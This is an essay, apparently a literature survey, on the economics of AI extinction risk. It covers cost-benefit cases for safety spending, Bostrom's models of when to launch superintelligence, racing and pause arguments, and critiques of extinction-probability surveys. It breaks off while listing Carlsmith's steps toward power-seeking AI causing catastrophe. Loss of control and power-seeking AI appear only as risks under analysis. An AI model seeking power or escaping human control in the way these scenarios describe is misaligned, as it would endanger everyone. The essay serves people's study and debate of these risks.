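The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner applied cost-benefit analysis to extinction risks in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. Because nobody has a reliable probability for many of these risks, he divided current spending on a danger by the loss it would cause. The result is the probability at which that spending would be about right. If the real probability is clearly higher, governments should spend more.

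In *The Big One*, the reviewer Edward Parson (2007) works through Posner's asteroid example. An asteroid two kilometers wide might kill 1.5 billion people, a loss of $3 quadrillion at $2 million a life. Spending $4 million a year would be right if the annual chance of such an impact were about one in 800 million. The estimated chance is about one in 250,000, so the case for spending more is strong.

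For risks below one in a million, however, Posner cut the value of a life to $50,000. He put the cost of an asteroid that killed all 6 billion people then alive at $600 trillion, after doubling the deaths to allow for people who would never be born. That is only a fifth of the cost he gave to an impact killing a quarter as many people. Parson found no good reason for the cut, and restoring the usual value would strengthen Posner's conclusion.

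His more serious objection is that Posner compares total spending with the total expected loss and ignores how much each extra dollar reduces the risk. If a cheap measure can eliminate a danger, the best amount to spend may be far below the expected loss. Jones's model has a term for how much spending lowers the risk, but its value is still a guess.

Jason Matheny made more formal estimates in 2007. He found that halving the chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact this century would be worth far more than it cost, according to *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025). But he thought that studies of extinction need not discount future lives, so his result does not count only people alive today.

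Shulman and Thornley try to make the case without counting future generations. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war together imply a 17% risk of such a catastrophe over the next century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. On these estimates, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

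They propose a package of measures that they expect to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade, and they assume it would lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their calculation is deliberately cautious:

- Each American's risk of death falls by 0.055 points, because a catastrophe kills at least five-ninths of the population. Among 330 million people, that saves 181,500 expected lives.
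- At $7 million a life, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
- If all the benefit arrives after ten years and is discounted at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.
- About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are already alive, so their share is about $517 billion.

The package passes the test even if only living Americans are counted. It would break even if it lowered the risk by about 0.08 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate than 0.1. At 0.5 points, with the department's main value of life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits exceed the costs by more than 20 to 1.

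Most of this money would go to preventing pandemics. AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion, or about $1 billion a year. By contrast, 15.8% of US GDP is about $4.4 trillion a year. Both papers call for more spending than today, but the amounts differ by a factor of several thousand.

The smaller proposal is much easier to defend. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, spending $10 billion on AI safety pays for itself if it has a one-in-50,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe. People with very different estimates of p(doom) could accept that the chance is at least that high.

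### Where the spending stops short of longtermism

Cost-benefit analysis limits spending to what safety is worth to the citizens who pay for it. Shulman and Thornley argue that a government acting on the vast value of future lives would go much further. It might pay researchers to stay away from slightly risky technologies, build underground colonies whose residents never leave, and cut pensions and medical care to fund these measures, and voters would reject it. Longtermists can avoid the most extreme demands by accepting moral limits on what governments may force people to sacrifice, but those limits do not determine how much a government should spend on a given reduction in risk.

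Ordinary cost-benefit analysis and longtermism differ most clearly on refuges, where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilization. Refuges would save few people alive today, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis provides little reason to build them, but a longtermist might consider them among the best investments available.

Shulman and Thornley would justify government spending on refuges by counting what citizens are willing to pay for their moral commitments. If Americans would contribute an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year. Longtermists could try to persuade people to contribute more, but should not ask governments to spend more than citizens are willing to pay.

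They believe this policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist one, because the best measures would already be funded and later ones would add less. In their example, two measures each halve a different step toward a catastrophe that has a 1% chance of happening. The first lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points, and the second by only another 0.25. The example gives a good reason to expect diminishing returns, but it doesn't show how quickly they diminish. On a longtermist view, even a small remaining difference in risk could be worth more than everything the cheaper policy achieves.

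### What the sums leave uncertain

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from small risks that people face separately. Barrett (2017) avoids using it for global catastrophes because it may be inappropriate at that scale. Parson notes that standard models keep the value constant only for risks up to about one in a thousand. Jones applies it to a risk ten times larger, which people would pay a large share of their income to avoid. His model partly accounts for this, since giving up consumption becomes more painful as people spend more on reducing the risk.

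He does not discuss whether it matters that everyone would die together. It might not matter to a purely selfish person, whose own death would be equally bad for them either way. But most people would also pay to protect their children and friends, and the wages of roofers and test pilots do not measure how much. Shulman and Thornley suggest placing a higher value on preventing deaths from nuclear winter or an engineered plague, just as some agencies have recommended a higher value for preventing cancer deaths than accidental ones.

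The effectiveness of spending is harder to defend because no one has measured it. Shulman and Thornley imagine a large set of worlds that match what we know about ours, and find it plausible that their $400 billion package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. In Jones's baseline, the same amount would lower extinction risk from AI by only about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth as much. The two figures cover different dangers, so they can both be right. Jones deals with the uncertainty by simulating almost every possible level of effectiveness, but the average of his results still depends on how likely he assumes each level to be.

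A lack of money may also not be the main limit on safety. Parson makes this point about bioterrorism, where the main proposals involve police powers, controls on research and restrictions on civil liberties. Tsimerman conceded that a treaty to slow AI development might matter more than any research budget. Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic risks from AI at less than $100 million a year. One percent of US GDP is about 2,800 times $100 million, and a field so small would struggle to use that much money well.

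A partial reply is that most of what Americans "spent" during the pandemic was output they did without, so slower AI development could count as spending too. Jones also notes that AI companies do not bear the full cost of the risks they impose on others, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury as *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the government minister Andrew Leigh cited Jones's case for spending 1% of GDP a year. He also attributed a figure above 8% to Jones's "baseline selfish calibration", but that figure is the average of the simulations. Leigh used the results to ask why governments spend so little if prevention is in their own citizens' interest, but did not propose a budget. He argued that each country has a reason to let others pay, because every country benefits when one makes AI safer,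 and that voters rarely reward a government for preventing a disaster.

Jones's model cannot show whether slowing AI is worth the cost, because he takes the arrival of AI and the income it brings as given. In an earlier model, he examined the choice to develop AI and found that fairly large risks of extinction can be worth taking if AI also helps people live longer.

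## The case for accepting some risk to gain the benefits

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from aging and disease. If superintelligence could cure these conditions, forgoing it would also lead to deaths. Bostrom (2026) builds a series of models on this point in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Unlike his *Astronomical Waste*, the paper takes a person-affecting view and counts only people already alive.

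Bostrom is answering writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on superintelligent AI and argue in a 2025 book that if anyone builds it, everyone will die. He replies that everyone alive today will also die if nobody builds it. Critics often compare AI development to Russian roulette, where a person who declines to play is safe. Bostrom prefers to compare it to heart surgery on a patient who may die on the operating table but will die of the disease without the operation.

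### Launching now or never

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He puts average remaining life expectancy at 40 years, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that a successful launch would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

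(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The threshold is much lower if AI does less for health. If it raises remaining life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the highest risk worth taking is 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

This calculation treats 1,400 years of life as 35 times as valuable as 40. But few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or kills them immediately, even with a small bonus for playing. Bostrom therefore also uses the utility function u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where the curvature, γ, measures how quickly extra years lose value. Estimates of γ from health economics range from 0.15 to 0.35, and he uses 0.26 in his main results.

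He also discounts the future, usually at 3% a year, so a year of life counts for less the further away it is. At that rate, 40 years of expected life are worth about 18 years today, and 1,400 years are worth only about 33.

The table applies these adjustments to the choice between launching now and never launching. For simplicity, the calculation treats each average lifespan as if everyone would live exactly that long. The last column uses a curvature of 0.9, well above Bostrom's range.

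| Life after a successful launch | Highest risk worth taking, no curvature | Curvature 0.26 | Curvature 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 93% | 30% |
| 60 years | 33% | 26% | 4% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% | 44% | 35% | 6% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3%, each year twice as good | 72% | 61% | 12% |

The 97% figure is sensitive to its assumptions, and discounting alone more than halves it. The right curvature is also uncertain, because the estimates come from a field that studies ordinary human lifespans and may not hold for lives of 1,400 years. Readers can test their own preferences by imagining a treatment that multiplies their remaining life by ten if it doesn't kill them. With a curvature of 0.26 they would accept up to an 82% risk of death, so anyone who would refuse that risk has a higher curvature. With a curvature of 0.9 they would accept up to a 21% risk.

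### How long to wait

Developers can also delay the launch while safety research reduces the risk. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk of catastrophe is p₀ today and falls at a rate r per year. People die at a rate m₀ = 1/40 per year before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. If the launch happens after t years, expected remaining life is

(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by 1,400 years. Expected life is longest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

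p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If the risk is already below p*, the model recommends launching immediately. The table shows what the formula implies, with waits in years.

| Annual fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 10% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| 5% | 32% | 0 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| 10% | 19% | 0 | 0.7 | 9 | 14 |
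| 20% | 10% | 0.1 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| 50% | 3% | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4 | 5 |

In the model, the best wait is short when safety research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes low. Unless the risk starts extremely high, the best wait is also short when research is very slow, because waiting reduces the risk very little. Launching can be the best choice even when the risk is still high. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, people should wait about nine years and then accept a 32% chance that everyone dies.

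Discounting at 3% lengthens that nine-year wait to 15 years, because distant benefits count for less. But if life after the launch would be twice as good as life now, discounting shortens the wait from 8.5 years to 5.7, because impatient people want the better life sooner. Adding risk aversion lengthens this shorter wait to about nine years with a curvature of 0.26, and to about 15 with a curvature of 0.9. Risk aversion thus affects when to launch less than whether to launch.

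More seriously, the model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. At a death rate of one in 40 per year, about 205 million people would die in the first year. The actual figure is 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of the world's population. Bostrom's rate gives the right average lifespan, but it applies the same risk of death at every age, even though most people alive today will die decades from now.

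The difference can reverse the recommendation. Suppose the risk is 20% and a year of research would cut it by a twentieth, to 19%. Waiting is worthwhile if this one percentage point reduction outweighs the year's deaths. In Bostrom's model, those deaths are equivalent to about 1.9 points of risk, so he would launch. At the actual death rate, they are equivalent to about 0.5 points, so waiting is better.

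Delay also harms some people more than others. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low risk of death that Bostrom expects AI to provide, so waiting does them almost no harm at first unless they also expect AI to improve their lives. An 80-year-old may not live to see a later launch. Bostrom argues that giving priority to people who are worse off strengthens the case for speed, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose and are less able to wait. He rejects the view that people have had a full life by about 70, which would favor a longer delay, because much of what makes extra years unattractive in old age is illness and loneliness, which AI might cure.

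A medical breakthrough without superintelligence would also mean fewer deaths during a delay. If people were confident that aging-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they would expect about as many deaths from a 50-year delay as they now expect from a delay of less than ten years. Bostrom thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is still decades away.

### A pause before deployment

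So far we have assumed that the risk falls at a constant rate, but Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive just after developers build a system capable of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Until then, researchers can only study weaker systems. Afterwards, they can test the AGI system itself under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their work. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several years of slower progress, and then very little.

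In this version, the best policy is often to build AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. When Bostrom also lets the decision-maker choose the speed of development, going faster before the pause is often best. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The conclusion depends on his assumption that there will be a burst of safety progress at the end, and he has no evidence of how large that burst would be.

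Tests can make the pause more useful. Bostrom supposes that developers think their system's risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, for an average of 50%. The system's chance of failing each test equals its risk. A single pass lowers the average estimate to about 20%, and a single failure raises it to about 80%, ignoring any safety work done in the meantime. Developers should launch soon if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it fails. Bostrom stresses that tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

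Waiting for information can be better than launching even when an immediate launch has a positive expected value. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of producing a gain of 10 units and a 20% chance of causing a loss of 30. Launching now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If a year of testing would reveal whether the system is dangerous, and the delay would reduce the gain to 9, waiting is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, because nobody would launch the system if it proved dangerous.

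Waiting has an advantage because a bad launch is irreversible. If people could undo one and lose only 3 units, launching immediately would be worth 7.4, and the best way to learn about the system would be to use it. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) model a society that learns about a new technology's dangers over time. They find that it should adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. For extinction risk, gradual adoption works only if limited use reveals the danger before it becomes fatal.

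### Risking extinction for economic growth

Bostrom's results depend mainly on longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones instead asked how much extinction risk people should accept for faster economic growth. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, explains the model and extends it. A society can run an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g but carries an extinction risk δ each year. It must decide how many years, T, to run the AI before switching it off. To keep the model simple, Jones assumes that people face all the risk at the start and then enjoy the higher consumption permanently. They choose T to maximize

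e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)),

the chance of survival multiplied by the utility of the consumption they end up with. The best time to stop is when a year of life is worth g/δ times annual consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about six times annual consumption today, and the multiple rises as people get richer. If AI brings 30% growth and a 1% annual risk, people should run it until the multiple reaches 30.

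The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value. Suppose AI brings 10% annual growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction, so that people should stop when the multiple reaches ten. If utility is logarithmic, so that every doubling of consumption is equally valuable (a curvature of 1), they should run the AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and the total extinction risk is 33%. With a curvature of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has grown by 57% and the total risk is about 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, they should never switch the AI on, because growth divided by annual risk is then five, which is less than today's multiple of six.

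Longer lives change the result because extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. In a more detailed version of the model, AI can halve mortality from 1% a year to 0.5%. If people discount their own future at 1% a year, this raises the value of their remaining life from 50 years to about 67. They should accept an extinction risk of up to 25% for that alone, even if they place no value on becoming richer.

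Houlden adds the possibility that the economy grows by 2% a year without AI. Forgoing AI then means giving up less, and in one case the optimal length of time to run it falls from 37 years to 15.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find a much lower limit on acceptable risk. They imagine a benevolent planner choosing between ordinary growth of 1.75% a year and growth of 30% a year with AI. The planner discounts the future at 3% a year and has a utility curvature of 1.5, which they consider realistic. This planner would accept at most a 0.28% chance that AI causes immediate extinction. With a curvature of 1 the limit is 45%, and with a curvature of 2 it is about 0.001%. When curvature is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so even unlimited wealth can improve life by only a limited amount.

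The 0.28% limit also depends on how close people already are to that ceiling. The paper's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, at which the model treats life as no better than death. This is about the ratio one would get by setting subsistence at one dollar a year. That ratio makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with the six that Jones uses. With consumption at 16 times subsistence, which matches Jones's value of six at this curvature, the planner would accept a risk of about 16%.

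Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much the planner would pay to remove the risk if society could not stop AI development. Even a planner with a curvature of 1, who is fairly tolerant of risk, would pay at least 10% of consumption every year to remove a 1% risk of immediate extinction and a further 1% risk 50 years later. At 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner would pay about 25%.

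This conclusion holds up better. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, it is still worth paying about 15% to remove only the immediate 1% risk, at the same growth and discount rates. But that is true only if the spending removes the risk completely, and no one has shown that any amount could.

The 97% and 0.28% limits on acceptable risk are based on different assumed benefits from AI. In Bostrom's model, people gain more than a thousand years of life, while the planner in Growiec and Prettner's model gains only consumption. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that the planner would accept more risk if AI also protected humanity from other causes of extinction, but they think AI is far more dangerous than those causes.

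### How fast delay lowers the risk

A short delay benefits people alive today if the catastrophe it prevents outweighs the deaths that happen during the delay. The table shows how much the risk must fall during a one-year delay for the delay to increase expected life. It uses Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years and assumes no discounting and no improvement in the quality of life.

| Risk if launched today | Fall needed during the year at Bostrom's death rate (2.5%) | Fall needed during the year at the actual death rate (0.76%) |
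|---|---|---|
| 1% | No fall is enough | 68% |
| 5% | 47% | 13% |
| 10% | 22% | 6% |
| 20% | 10% | 3% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.6% |

At the actual death rate, someone who puts the risk at 10% should support a year's delay if it would lower the risk to just under 9.4%. Someone who puts it at 1% should do so only if the delay would cut the risk by more than two-thirds, to about 0.3%. The required reduction is larger if AI would make life much better. With a 3% discount rate and a life twice as good after the launch, someone who starts at 10% should support the delay only if it would cut the risk by about 19%, to 8.1%.

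No one has measured how fast delay would lower the risk. The rates in Bostrom's tables are assumptions chosen to cover a wide range. Houlden assumes that a six-month pause would cut AI's annual extinction risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most cases the pause then lowers the future's value by around 0.4%, but in the best case it raises it by 3.3%. Houlden later found an error in the code for choosing the best length of pause. With the corrected code, pausing is the better choice in more cases.

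The indirect evidence is mixed. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that only about 400 people worldwide worked on AI alignment in 2022, and another that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. A field this small could probably make faster progress with more people and money, but a pause would not automatically provide them. They also argue that developers must align a superintelligent system correctly on the first critical attempt, because they may be unable to correct it afterwards. If so, research on weaker systems may not reveal the problems that matter most.

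Calls to slow AI development do not show how much a year of delay would reduce the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares, like Tsimerman, think that slowing AI would make it safer. They want a treaty with no end date, and they hope that genetically enhanced researchers could eventually make superintelligence safe.

A person who puts the risk at 10% or more can support a short delay without being very optimistic about safety research, even if they care only about people alive today. The case for a delay of decades is much weaker on this view, because more of those people die each year as they age, and safety research slows once the easiest problems are solved.

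### If someone else will build it

The calculations so far assume that someone can decide whether and when to launch AI for the whole world, but a single company cannot. If it stops, its rivals may continue, so it should compare the risk from its own system with the risk from theirs. Suppose a careful developer's system would carry a 10% extinction risk and a less careful rival's would carry 15%. If the rival will finish anyway, the careful developer lowers the risk from 15% to 10% by finishing first.

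But competition can also make both developers less careful. Suppose racing raises the careful developer's risk to 14% and its rival's to 20%, and each is equally likely to win. The average risk is then 17%, higher than the 15% if the careful developer had stayed out and left the rival to work alone. The race argument therefore depends on how likely the careful developer is to win and how much its participation speeds up the others, and every developer has an incentive to believe it is the careful one.

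Each company may be right that stopping alone would achieve little, but that does not justify the race as a whole, because all of them would be safer if they stopped together. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects are equally advanced when dangerous systems are close to being built, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centers are idle.

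A leading developer could also use up its lead by pausing to take extra precautions. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and the pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he says that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is a few months. This is a problem for his plan to build AGI quickly and pause before deployment, since a close race leaves little time for the pause.

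He lists many ways a broader pause could backfire. Governments might exempt military projects, which would move AI development out of public view. Developers might continue in less cooperative countries. Computer hardware and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advances more suddenly when the pause ends. A pause might also become permanent, either because people keep putting off a frightening decision or because each new generation has its own reasons to wait. Strict worldwide enforcement would make cheating harder, but it would also make a permanent ban more likely and could give the enforcers dangerous power.

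### Consent, preferences and future people

Many readers took the 97% threshold as a claim that a 97% risk of extinction is acceptable. Bostrom has answered that the model shows only that, given its assumptions, launching AI would increase life expectancy at any risk below that level. The model ignores how benefits are distributed and how extra years lose value, so he added more complex models. He writes in the paper that even those do not support any particular policy on their own.

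Bostrom's model has a further problem. One of his footnotes says that p(doom) can stand for the expected share of humanity that would die. The model therefore treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as equal to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would condemn the second option, though it at least leaves survivors who could rebuild civilization. Bostrom has replied that randomly killing people may be morally different from allowing a technology to advance, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes. Both points are reasonable, but they imply that life expectancy alone cannot settle the question.

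In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom ignores what most people want. He thinks the average person would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom does consider people's concern for others, but he argues that it roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake while the grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents. His argument covers only concern for people alive today, but many people also want humanity to continue after they die.

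Häggström also argues that developers need informed consent before they put everyone at risk. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population. A defender of Bostrom could answer that a ban also imposes a choice, since some people who would have taken the risk will die waiting. But a delay, unlike extinction, leaves the survivors free to choose differently later, which is a good reason to require more agreement for a launch than for a pause.

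Bostrom's choice to exclude future people affects the result most. Häggström finds this choice striking because Bostrom helped found longtermism, and worries that policymakers will treat the paper as a recommendation. Bostrom says he left the impersonal view for later work and does not regard the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics.

A modest concern for humanity's future sharply lowers the highest acceptable risk. Suppose that people value humanity's survival after their own deaths as much as 1,400 extra years of life for themselves, and that humanity would survive without AI. The highest acceptable risk then falls from 97% to 1 − (40 + 1,400)/(1,400 + 1,400), or 49%. If they value humanity's survival ten times as much, the highest acceptable risk is 9%. Both figures would be higher if humanity faced a large risk of extinction without AI and superintelligence could reduce that risk.

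## The case against relying on extinction probabilities

The calculations so far all start from a probability of catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no such estimate is reliable enough for governments to act on. They reissued the essay in 2026 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, adding that the estimates then driving public debate were no more rigorous than the earlier ones.

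Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting what people may do because of an estimated probability of extinction, for example by limiting the release of AI models that anyone can download and modify. They accept that people can put probabilities on events that have never happened, and Narayanan advises a panel of experts who forecast AI progress. But they argue that a government owes the people it restricts a reason those people could accept. If the reason is a probability, someone has to be able to explain where it came from.

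### Three ways to justify a probability

A forecaster can defend a probability by pointing to similar past cases, deriving it from a theory, or asking people to trust the forecaster's judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for extinction from AI.

Car insurers estimate risk from past accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a different comparison group might change their estimate by 20%. For extinction by AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these is evidence about whether anyone can build superintelligence or keep control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal considers extrapolating from deaths that AI has already caused. There are too few for a good trend line, and any trend would describe today's technology rather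 than the later systems that people worry about.

To estimate the risk from asteroids, astronomers can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and physicists can calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. No comparable theory connects the abilities of AI systems to human survival. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people would lose control of such AI.

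The remaining reason to accept an extinction probability is trust in the forecaster. But a good record on elections is weak evidence of skill at predicting something so different, and ordinary records show little about how well someone judges rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. Showing that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

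Their conclusion that no one could detect such an overestimate goes too far, because it assumes a record with few forecasts of rare events. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens. If the forecasts were right, that result had only a 5% chance, so a tester who asked only about rare events could catch a large overestimate fairly quickly. The tester would still have to assume that a person who judges floods and bank failures well also judges extinction by AI well, which brings back the problem of finding similar cases.

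Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that most estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules may also push estimates up. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an uncertain forecaster has a reason to report the higher end of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor don't discuss why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions.

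The point about scoring is weaker than it looks, because the scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting the average of the risks they consider possible, weighted by likelihood, and an expected-value calculation needs that average. For example, a forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% gets the best expected score by reporting 5.05%. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that the rule has this effect, and say that the average may differ from what we would intuitively call the forecaster's true belief.

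Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be possible to disprove. Hubinger's estimate is hard to disprove because humanity's survival ten years after he made it would be consistent with a 10% risk, and nobody would be left to check the estimate if humanity died out.

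### The estimates and the questions behind them

The largest set of estimates comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In December 2024 it emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In the survey's general question, AI Impacts asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction or an equally lasting and "severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. The commentator Richard Hanania gives the lower and upper quartiles as 1% and 25%, and takes the spread to mean that the field cannot agree on anything.

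This question covers more than extinction, and it has no deadline. Someone who expects humans to survive but to lose control of their future centuries from now could answer 50% and still put extinction by 2050 near zero. Setting a deadline may have mattered less than one would expect. For the 2023 round, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% on the general question, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean of 14.4% on a version limited to the next 100 years.

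The median estimate doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the 2024 question, 51% of the researchers gave at least 10%, barely enough to make the median 10%.

Nine in ten of the invited researchers did not respond, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tested the 2023 round for this kind of bias, and Katja Grace later defended the surveys' methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Such tests can compare respondents with non-respondents on traits that can be looked up, such as where they work, but not on how worried they are. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably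 underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts recruits from.

Estimates can depend heavily on who answers. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered a nearly identical question before the event began, and their median was in the 40–60% range. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, a preprint of November 2026, posed AI Impacts' question to AI systems word for word. The systems' agreement with the human median is weak support for it, because they learn from human writing that includes published estimates.

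In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, brought 169 people together for a tournament lasting several months. Among other things, they estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor call the tournament the best exercise of its kind. The AI experts' median estimate was 3%, with the middle half of their answers between 0.25% and 12%. The median was 0.38% among superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events such as the outcomes of elections and wars. The institute paid participants for persuading one another, but few changed their minds.

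The institute then tried to find out why in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It asked 22 people, some worried and some skeptical, to look for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their views. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%. One of the best questions they found was expected to narrow that gap of roughly 20 percentage points by about one. The two groups were much closer on whether AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years, at 40% and 30%. Part of the dispute is therefore about how soon the danger will arrive, and neither argument nor the next few years of evidence seems likely to settle it.

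In spring 2026 the institute asked a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public about a disaster in which AI kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's summary of a Bloomberg article. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a newer project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, has AI systems make the predictions. Harford reports that these systems put the chance of AI killing about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%.

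A much looser definition produces much higher figures. An MIT study defined catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so a single financial crash could qualify. The study's 272 experts rated 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause such a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

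| Who answered, and when | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar permanent disempowerment | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| AI experts, late 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters, late 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI systems, 2026 | About a billion deaths | 2050 | Below 5% |
| MIT panel, late 2025 | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to democracy or privacy | 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

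Most of these figures are compatible because they concern different outcomes and dates, but some conflict. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% for extinction within a decade is incompatible with the AI systems' figure of less than 5% for a billion deaths by 2050, since extinction would kill far more than a billion people.

Estimates from individuals are even harder to compare, since they often depend on unstated conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Irving was speaking in a series of interviews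 whose makers found people through their own contacts and acknowledge that the sample is not representative.

Low estimates can also depend on unstated conditions. As a commenter on Hanania's post points out, some optimistic forecasters may expect governments to restrict dangerous AI. Citing their forecasts as evidence that regulation is unnecessary would then be circular.

### How breaking the problem into steps changes the answer

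One way to make an estimate easier to examine is to divide it into steps. In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered what would have to happen by 2070 for AI that seeks power to cause an existential catastrophe:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically in the world.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
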